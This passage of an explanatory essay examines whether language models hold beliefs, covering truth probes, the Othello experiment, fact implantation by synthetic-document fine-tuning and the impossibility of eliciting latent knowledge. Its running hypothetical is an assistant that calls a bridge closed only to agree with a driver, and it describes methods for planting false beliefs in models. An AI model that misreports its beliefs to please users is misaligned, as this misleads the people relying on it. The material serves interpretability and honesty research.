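The probability that the next entry is "crossed" then falls to about 0.22. The model's only task is to predict words, but it can do this well by keeping a running estimate of whether the bridge is open. The same estimate would help it predict a driver's complaint or a report of a late delivery.

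Shai and colleagues (2024), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained networks to predict the symbols in sequences from hidden Markov models, which are systems with unobserved states that determine how probable each visible symbol is. After training, the networks' activations encoded the probabilities of the hidden states, although the training data contained only symbols.

This needn't happen with ordinary text, which includes novels, jokes, lies and mistakes. To predict what a misinformed driver will write next, a model needs to know what the driver thinks. Knowing the truth may also help, but it often isn't necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that are easy to confuse with truth, such as being true and easily verifiable online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. For common topics, a model could probably predict text well by tracking one of these instead.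 Herrmann and Levinstein take seriously the hypothesis that models track truth, but they are also open to the possibility that models have no beliefs.

### Harding's conditions and the Othello experiment

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property of a model's input if it meets all three:

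- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment with the board game Othello shows how to apply them. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so the colour of a square can change long after someone plays there. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict mostly legal moves, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

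To test for information, the researchers trained probes, which are separate classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This doesn't prove that the network itself tracks the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might only preserve the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules and works out the board from the moves.

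The test for use deals with this possibility. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that they encoded a different colour for a square, but left the list of moves alone. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. A network that relied only on the list would be expected to make the same predictions as before.

The same intervention shows how the state could misrepresent the board. After the change, the activations might encode a black disc where the moves had put a white one, and the network could output a move that is illegal in the actual game. The only board is the one the moves describe, so the state can't count as a correct representation of an altered board.

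Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a separate condition. Harding includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. It seems worth keeping as a test, because if a state's proposed content covers every circumstance in which the state occurs, the state can never misrepresent, which is how the disjunction problem arises.

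The Othello experiment is early work on a network that learned a single game, and later findings are mixed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, and the same continuations are then legal, so a network with a coherent model of the game should treat those lists alike. They applied tests of this kind to Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that networks that did well on earlier tests had internal models that varied in coherence. The results for city maps were poor. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the Othello network's moves depended on thousands of separate, specific rules as well as its model of the board.

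In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues traced the intermediate steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, takes between input and output, and found that it combined separately stored facts to answer a question. So the use of internal representations isn't limited to toy networks, though a model that uses them can also rely on shortcuts.

We also can't use Othello to find out whether a state tracks the world or the text, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a notice doesn't determine whether a bridge is open. To apply Harding's conditions to the assistant, a researcher could check whether a probe can distinguish "open" from "closed" in its activations, then change the activation pattern to "closed" and see whether the assistant recommends the detour. She could also give it an out-of-date notice and see whether the pattern leads it to send lorries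 to a closed bridge, but that result would fit a state that represents either the notice or the bridge. Adding a message from a driver who has just met a barrier across the road would be more informative. The pattern should then change if it tracks the bridge, but stay the same if it tracks what the notice lists.

### What makes a representation like a belief

A model could represent the bridge as open while merely supposing that it is. For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and to use that mark to work out what to write. They set four conditions, which a state can meet to different degrees. For each condition, the table gives an example of a state that meets it but fails another.

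| Condition | What it requires | A state that meets it | What that state fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on settled questions where the model should know the answer | It marks "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" as true alike, but the test contains no sentences with "not" | Coherence |
| Coherence | The marks obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | It marks what is true in a driving game where no bridge ever closes | Accuracy |
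| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for every subject | It separates truths from falsehoods about bridges, sums and capital cities, but changing it never affects the output | Use |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | It guides advice about bridges, but the model marks truths about sums in some other way | Uniformity |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, as the belief that the bridge is open would be if the notice were out of date. They decided that this is much harder to test and doesn't explain success. Since they only require accuracy on well-chosen questions, one false belief about a bridge wouldn't disqualify the state. However, using accuracy to identify beliefs risks making later judgements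 of their accuracy circular. The example in the table shows that accuracy can't be the only condition. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that a proposed method of detecting belief failed on sentences with negations.

Researchers can test whether a state is coherent without knowing which propositions are true. If a state gives "The bridge is open" a probability of 0.7, it should give "The bridge is not open" 0.3, and it should give "The bridge is open and the road is dry" no more than 0.7. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state must give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers also need to test for accuracy, because a consistent fiction can pass these coherence tests.

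Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it is meant to let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know what it thinks. They accept that a model without a single representation of truth could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. If neuroscientists found that people store facts about places and facts about numbers differently, nobody would conclude that people have no beliefs. A lack of uniformity seems to make a model's beliefs harder to measure without giving us a reason to deny that it has them.

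Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what it means for a model to use an internal state with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and has an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Normally it recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses that state. Use of a belief is harder to test than use of a board position, because a belief's effect depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, but the two behave very differently.

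The driver's assistant says "closed" after she objects. If its activations still mark "The bridge is open" as true, and changing that mark changes the route it plots, that is good evidence that it says "closed" only to agree with her. Its spoken answer might not change, because an assistant that is only agreeing with her will say "closed" either way. So researchers should test whether the assistant uses the representation in several tasks, not only in the conversation where they suspect insincerity.

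They might also find that the mark changes each time the driver asks "Are you sure?" Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some stability within a conversation may be reasonable to expect, but they leave open whether to require it. Their coherence condition applies only to what a model believes at one time, so an assistant could meet all four conditions and still form a new belief about the bridge after every question.

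## Measuring what a model represents as true

A researcher can train a truth probe to check whether the assistant's activations still represent "The bridge is open" as true after it has given in to the driver. A truth probe is a classifier, like the ones in the Othello experiment, but it is trained to separate true sentences from false ones. True and false sentences usually differ in other ways too, and the classifier will use any difference that helps separate them.

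### From matched sentences to an intervention

The procedure has five steps, and each one excludes some of the ways to go wrong.

1. Write true statements and false ones that match them, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" against "Lyon is in Peru" and "Lima is in France". Each word appears equally often in both sets, so the probe can't succeed by reacting to single words, to the topic or to length.
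2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, usually in a layer near the middle. By then the model has processed the whole statement. The researcher can also record the first layer, where the activations hold little more than the last token itself. If a probe does just as well there, the statements don't match well enough.
3. Fit a probe of the form $p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$. Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. A probe this simple can't do much reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably done most of the work.
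4. Test the probe on new topics and on negated sentences. New topics exclude a probe that has learned something about cities. Negated sentences exclude one that reacts to "Lyon" and "France" belonging together, since they appear together in "Lyon is not in France" too.
5. Add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model performs a task, and see whether its behaviour changes more than it does after an equally large push in a random direction. If it does, the direction affects behaviour and doesn't merely carry information.

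As a small example of the third step, suppose $h$ contains only the numbers 0.8 and −0.5, the weights are 2 and 1, and $b$ is −0.3. Then $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69. Real models have thousands of activations per token, often more than the researcher has statements. When there are more activations than statements, some choice of $w$ will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The fourth step is essential because a perfect score on the training statements is then uninformative.

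### The search for a truth direction

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and a probe would be most useful for exactly those statements. Burns and colleagues turned each yes-or-no question into a statement $x^+$ that answers yes and a statement $x^-$ that answers no. They then looked for the probe with the lowest average value of

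$$\bigl(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, but the second term adds a penalty of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 does better, with a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since a perfect probe and one with the opposite outputs both score zero.

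Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes could have a low loss and still classify statements poorly. They also found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained with labels on plain statements, often did no better than guessing on statements containing "not".

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the formula can't single out truth. A probe can have a loss of exactly zero by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a lorry. It gives $x^+$ a 1 and $x^-$ a 0 when the question mentions a lorry, and the reverse when it doesn't. In their experiments, when they added a character called Alice who gave her opinion of a film review, the probe could end up predicting Alice's opinion.

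In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) returned to labelled statements, using simple sentences about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. They found that the activations of Llama-2 models for true and false sentences separated along a straight line. A probe trained on one topic often worked on another, especially if the training set included negations or opposites. Shifting the activations along that line could also make a model treat false statements as true.

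Later results give less support to the idea of a single truth direction for all subjects. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset can transfer poorly to others, and that more varied training data helps. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in a model's own answers. These probes failed to transfer across datasets, which suggests that a model has several signs of truthfulness. Cheang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that when a model gives a wrong answer by drawing on what it has learned about the subject, its activations look much like those for a correct answer. A probe may then be detecting that the model has recalled something, whether or not it is right.

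Simple statements remain the easiest case. Someone probing the assistant about tonight's bridge would benefit from training the probe on sentences about notices, roads and closures as well as capital cities, and holding out some of those subjects for testing.

### Editing a single fact

A model is nearly always right about easy statements, so a probe that scores well on them could be detecting either what is true or what the model takes to be true. Researchers can separate the two by giving the model a false belief. Early attempts changed the weights where the model seemed to store a fact.

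In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find which activations affect a model's recall of a fact. They gave the model a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran the prompt again, adding random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", which disrupted the answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time and recorded which restorations brought "Seattle" back. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. They also changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model gave a different city.

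These edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Someone could edit an assistant to describe Harbour Road Bridge as closed, and it might still list the bridge among open crossings. The edit seems to have changed the answer to one form of question rather than a belief. But ordinary training produces a similar gap. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when asked about B. So the fact that an edit works in only one direction doesn't by itself show that the edited fact differs from the model's other knowledge.

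Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers causal tracing picks out also have almost no bearing on which layers are best to edit.

### Implanting a fact and then attacking it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model believe something false. They tested 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest method was to put the claim in the system prompt, using the best of 20 persuasive versions Claude wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits the model's weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because the model otherwise brought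 up the claim in unrelated conversations.

"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" tested whether models given a false claim would use it in other tasks without a reminder. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the tasks were writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and fine-tuned models both applied the false temperature. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in a model's weights, mostly failed. It requires each claim to be written as a subject and an object. Short versions left out the context that linked the claims together, and long versions made it unclear what the edit was changing. Using many more rewrites of each claim didn't help.

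The three methods differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it, and many defended it with details from their training documents. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, given up to 1,200 tokens to think, changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

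A model could do all this while only supposing that the claim was true. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend the claim was true. It did well on plain questions, but its performance dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The fine-tuned models held up much better, which is good evidence that they weren't just pretending.

The researchers then examined the activations by training an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applying it to each implanted claim and the fact it had replaced. For most claims, after either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe marked the false claim as true and the original fact as false. This is the right result for measuring belief, since the probe tracks what the model has accepted rather than the facts, though someone who wants a lie detector would count it as an error.

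A stricter test gave a different result. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had left alone. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. This method should find any single direction in the activations that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the stricter probe tell it from a truth after fine-tuning? |
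|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| An event within the period the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
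| A claim against basic world knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Telling the two apart doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on how "normal" a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. It also responded to features that are active for hypothetical scenarios. This is more worrying, because it suggests that a model may store some implanted claims rather like suppositions.

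The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were also brittle in conversation. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability a model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of success, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. Variety in the documents also mattered. For one of the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, the model's answers agreed with the claim 80% of the time when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time when they repeated 2,000 documents instead.

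A likely reason is that basic facts are connected to so much else. Very little depends on where a golfer plays, but the law of gravity bears on orbits, tides and the length of the year, and the model has read a huge number of texts on those subjects that fit the true law. The new documents contradict those texts without replacing them, so a critic can always find something the model still accepts that conflicts with the new claim. People probably resist false physics for a similar reason. If so, brittleness here doesn't count against the idea that models have beliefs, and may count slightly in its favour.

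The driver's assistant learned about the bridge from its prompt, so the result for prompted models is the most relevant. A standard probe would probably mark "The bridge is open" as true, but the assistant might still abandon the claim under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to strengthen such claims by training models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained models still gave up the claims after repeated objections. The assistant may hold to tonight's notice more firmly than it would to an implanted falsehood, because nothing in its training contradicts the notice.

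### Reading a direction and pushing along it

The last step of the procedure assumes that the direction a probe reads is also a good direction for steering the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this assumption on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

To see why it might fail, suppose $h$ has just two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average for true sentences than for false ones, but it also increases with sentence length. The second measures only length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. But the second number is the same, on average, for true and false sentences. A researcher who moves $h$ in the probe's direction therefore lowers the second number as much as she raises the first, so $h$ now represents the sentence as shorter than it is.

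Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, $\Sigma_W$ measures how the activations vary together within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction depends heavily on $\Sigma_W$, as the best probe did in the example. With a very large $\lambda$, it is $\Delta\mu$. A strong push along any direction can change behaviour just by disrupting the model, so the comparison used strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount for every direction.

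The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. The best probe ranked a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time in every model. But steering along that probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along $\Delta\mu$. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

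So the information that a probe reads only partly overlaps with the information that guides the model. If pushing activations along the probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the information, and the researcher may just have pushed in the wrong direction. If pushing along $\Delta\mu$ works, the researcher has shown that truth-related activations affect the model's behaviour, but not that the probe reads the activations responsible. The degree of overlap also depends on the set-up. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text format for probing and steering, a direction near Gemma's best probe steered truthfulness better than $\Delta\mu$, though a different direction steered it best.

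They also found that probes transfer well between models. When a map fitted only on neutral text carried a probe from one model to another, the probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Steering directions usually lost more of their effect in the transfer. Different models seem to represent such information in similar ways but use it rather differently, although the map may cause part of the loss.

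In another experiment, they pushed the models towards treating a question as one they couldn't answer. When a model had repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, the push led it to say it didn't know in 18–44% more cases. When it had repeated the answer in at least four of the five, the increase was only 2–5%. We would expect this difference if stable answers rest on something like a stronger belief. The push hardly ever produced the right answer.

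### Why training on answers can't guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that an assistant will report what it represents. Latent knowledge here is what a system knows about things its questioners can't observe. If training could make an assistant report what it represents, nobody would need probes.

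They take for granted that the system has beliefs, and represent these as a causal model of its surroundings, containing the same variables as the real causal structure. They also assume that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. An answer $y$ is honest if it is the system's best guess:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

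If an assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to a bridge being open, it is honest to answer "open" but not "closed". Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question will give an honest answer exactly when it gives a true one. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

Developers reward answers that seem true to whoever checks them. Suppose the checkers rely on the authority's notices, and every notice in training is current. An assistant that reports its best guess about the bridge and one that reports what the checkers will think then both earn full reward in training. They give different answers only when the notice is out of date and the assistant has better evidence. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method depends only on behaviour and does not favour some systems over others when all perform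 perfectly in training, it may produce the assistant that reports what the checkers will think. If the checkers make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable at the task it was rewarded for will repeat those mistakes, and so will be dishonest.

How much this matters in practice depends on which of the two assistants real training methods tend to produce, which the theorem doesn't establish. These methods are more likely to reach some solutions than others, for instance those close to the model's starting point. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal states as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible source of feedback. But probes can have the same ambiguity. If people supply the labels, "true" and "people would label it true" agree on every training statement,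 and the probe may track either. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels for this reason, but their method had too little information to rule out the alternatives.

### Representations that a model can put into words

If an assistant's answer conflicts with a probe's result, the assistant may be hiding something, or it may be unable to report the information the probe found. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a way to study the second possibility, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares information a model can report to a plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, and information it can't report to the posture adjustments the brain makes unnoticed.

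Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer, at the same token $t$ or any later token $t'$. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual conversion from activations to tokens gives a score for each word in the vocabulary. The activations dispose the model to produce the high-scoring words at some point, though not necessarily now. For example, when the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

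They then asked how much of a concept's representation matters for reporting it. They split the representation into a part made up of lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part between two concepts brought the new concept's name into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. For intermediate steps in reasoning, such as the spider, swapping the lens part changed the final answer in 61% of trials and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

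The model can also use information without going through the reportable part. Researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. The model then named the language as French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

This makes it harder to infer dishonesty from a probe. A truth probe uses whichever direction best separates the training sentences, and most of what the activations contain lies outside the reportable part. The assistant could therefore have information about the bridge that helps it predict text or choose a route but doesn't reach its answer to a direct question, in which case a wrong answer would not be a lie. Gurnee and colleagues used concepts like "soccer" and "Spanish" in these experiments, so finding out how often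 this happens would require applying the same split to a truth probe.

The lens can't replace a truth probe, because it shows single words and not propositions. If "open" appeared in the lens, we wouldn't know whether the assistant represents the bridge as open, as not open, or as something the driver asked about. Even telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear in the lens more often than giving no instruction about it.

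### What a reading supports

Suppose a researcher has followed all five steps, and her probe gives "The bridge is open" a score of 0.95 while the assistant tells the driver that it is closed. She can conclude that the assistant's activations for this sentence resemble its activations for sentences that people labelled true. If changing those activations also changes the route, she can also conclude that the assistant uses what the probe detects. She shouldn't read the 0.95 as the assistant's credence, because if the training statements are easy to separate, fitting the probe can push nearly every score close to 0 or 1, however uncertain the assistant is.

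A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting another property that correlates with truth in most sets of statements. Testing it on true sentences that lack the property and false sentences that have it helps to rule this out.

| What the probe might track instead | A sentence that helps to separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the sentence is to appear in text | "Lyon is not in Peru", which is true but which few people would write |
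| Common opinion | "Lightning can strike the same place twice", which is true although many people deny it |
| Coherence with what the surrounding text takes for granted | "The bridge is open", after a short story in which it is open and a real notice that closes it |

The likelihood reading is the easiest to test. Marks and Tegmark included sentences whose likelihood did not match their truth, and found that a probe trained to detect likely text did badly at picking out the true ones. It is harder to rule out that probes detect common opinion. The high scores on TruthfulQA seem to count against this reading, because many people get those questions wrong. However, Sadeghi and Becker fitted and tested their probes on that dataset alone. Its true answers may share other features, such as more cautious wording, which the probes could have learned instead.

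In the assistant's case, the most serious alternative is that the probe tracks coherence with the text, because all the assistant's information about tonight comes from that text. In Slocum and colleagues' study, a persuasive prompt made the standard probe mark many false claims as true, including claims that the model later gave up. The probe may therefore respond to whatever is currently treated as settled in the conversation. Whether it does so when a model is playing a character also matters for deciding if the probe has found the model's belief or the character's. After the driver's objection, a reading of "open" would be more informative, since the last few lines of the chat suggest that the bridge is closed. A reading of "closed" could mean that the assistant had changed its mind about the bridge, or only that the closure is now assumed in the conversation.

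## Deciding which entity holds the belief

Suppose the driver had opened the chat by asking the assistant to answer as Walt, a retired haulier who is sure that every bridge in the county closes at dusk. The traffic authority's notice, which lists the bridge as open, is still part of the input. When she asks about tonight, the assistant answers as Walt that the bridge is closed, while a truth probe marks "The bridge is open" as true. To judge whether the answer was honest, we first have to decide whether the speaker is the model, which doesn't seem to believe the bridge is closed, or Walt, who does.

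### The candidates

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the entities that philosophers have proposed as the owners of a language model's mental states, if there are any. With the company added, the candidates are:

- the weights, which every conversation with the model shares
- a running copy, meaning a particular machine that is running the model
- a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work
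- the thread, which is the conversation as a whole, even if a different model takes over partway through
- the persona, a character such as Walt or the default assistant
- the company that runs the service.

The running copy is the easiest to rule out. One processor can work on many conversations at once, and successive replies in a single conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California. The weights are a poor candidate too, at least for the belief about tonight's bridge, because they don't change during a conversation. Chalmers also rejects them because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts, so no single set of beliefs fits all of it. The weights are a better candidate for general knowledge. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in every chat, it would be odd to attribute a separate belief to each chat.

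The choice among the others depends on the account of belief. On a social-practice account, people must be able to hold the believer responsible, so it has to last and be able to answer challenges. A thread can answer, but only until the driver closes the chat. The company lasts longer and can also answer, but the assistant's statements count as the company's only if the company has endorsed their content. An interpretationist looks for a pattern of behaviour that one set of beliefs and desires explains, which favours the persona, since Walt is gloomy about every bridge. A representationalist looks for where the state about the bridge is stored. This favours the virtual instance, because the state is in the activations the model produces while processing this conversation.

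### Conversation threads

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think that an AI colleague, often with its own name, has emerged from their long conversations with a model. He asks what they are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin report that he wants the answer to meet five conditions: it really processes the inputs and produces the outputs, it persists through the conversation, its apparent beliefs and desires are coherent, they are the ones we attribute to it in theory, and it is a single system. A virtual instance fits these conditions well until the service switches models, as some services do between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Users don't feel that a new person has joined the chat when this happens, so Chalmers settles on the thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series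 of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. Chalmers compares this transfer to memory.

On this view, a scorekeeper shouldn't carry commitments over into a new chat, because the new chat is a different thread and didn't make the earlier claims. But then there is no entity that can be asked to explain a contradiction between the two chats.

Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript carries over from one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores lists of numbers for every token it processes and draws on them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what they carry looks like a plan. When researchers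 asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line, when the transcript contained no trace of the plan. That representation then influenced the words that led up to "rabbit".

This reply also counts against Chalmers. A different model can't use the stored numbers, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might plan to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with a change of model probably contains two minds in succession. But the same model usually has to recompute everything from the transcript too when it moves to another server, and they are willing to count this as one continuing instance because the result is almost identical. If similar content is enough for continuity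 there, it should also count toward continuity across models. Walt's driver has a notice in her chat that any competent model will read in much the same way, so a representation of the bridge as open would probably survive a switch that destroyed a planned rhyme.

Congdon takes the point about switching further by imagining someone who alternates between two models at every token. Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the text would still be coherent. If so, a coherent conversation doesn't show that any one thing persisted through it. Congdon also points out that a single instruction to play a villain immediately reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, although the thread continues. Either the thread's quasi-beliefs changed for no reason, or they belonged to something other than the thread.

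### Characters and whoever plays them

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. A year later, he and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. The model can produce a huge range of characters, including the helpful assistant. We can then say that Walt believes the bridge is closed, in the way we say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, without attributing Walt's belief to the model.

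The comparison with an actor fits only partly. An actor who plays Hamlet has opinions of his own, and we call his lines pretence because they can differ from those opinions. If the model has no opinions, it isn't clear what it would be pretending. Beckmann and Butlin make a different criticism, that the view underrates how stable some characters are. A character with a fixed place in the model's activations is more than a passing performance. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from teachers and librarians at one end to ghosts and demons at the other, with the default assistant near the librarians.

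Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the default character a larger role. In their view, a model learns in its first stage of training to simulate many kinds of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story. Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. This makes sense if the model uses what it learns about a character when simulating it.

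The view has trouble explaining mistakes. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. They place a model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" in the second group, saying that the model itself doesn't know the answer, which is close to attributing beliefs to the model. Walt's "closed" belongs in the first group and an answer based on an out-of-date notice belongs in the second, so explaining both requires considering what the model represents as well as what the character thinks.

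Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. The two extreme views are that the model is a neutral engine and only its characters have goals, and that it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* message, in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, whereas the model it was trained from usually gave each result close to 50% in such tests. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

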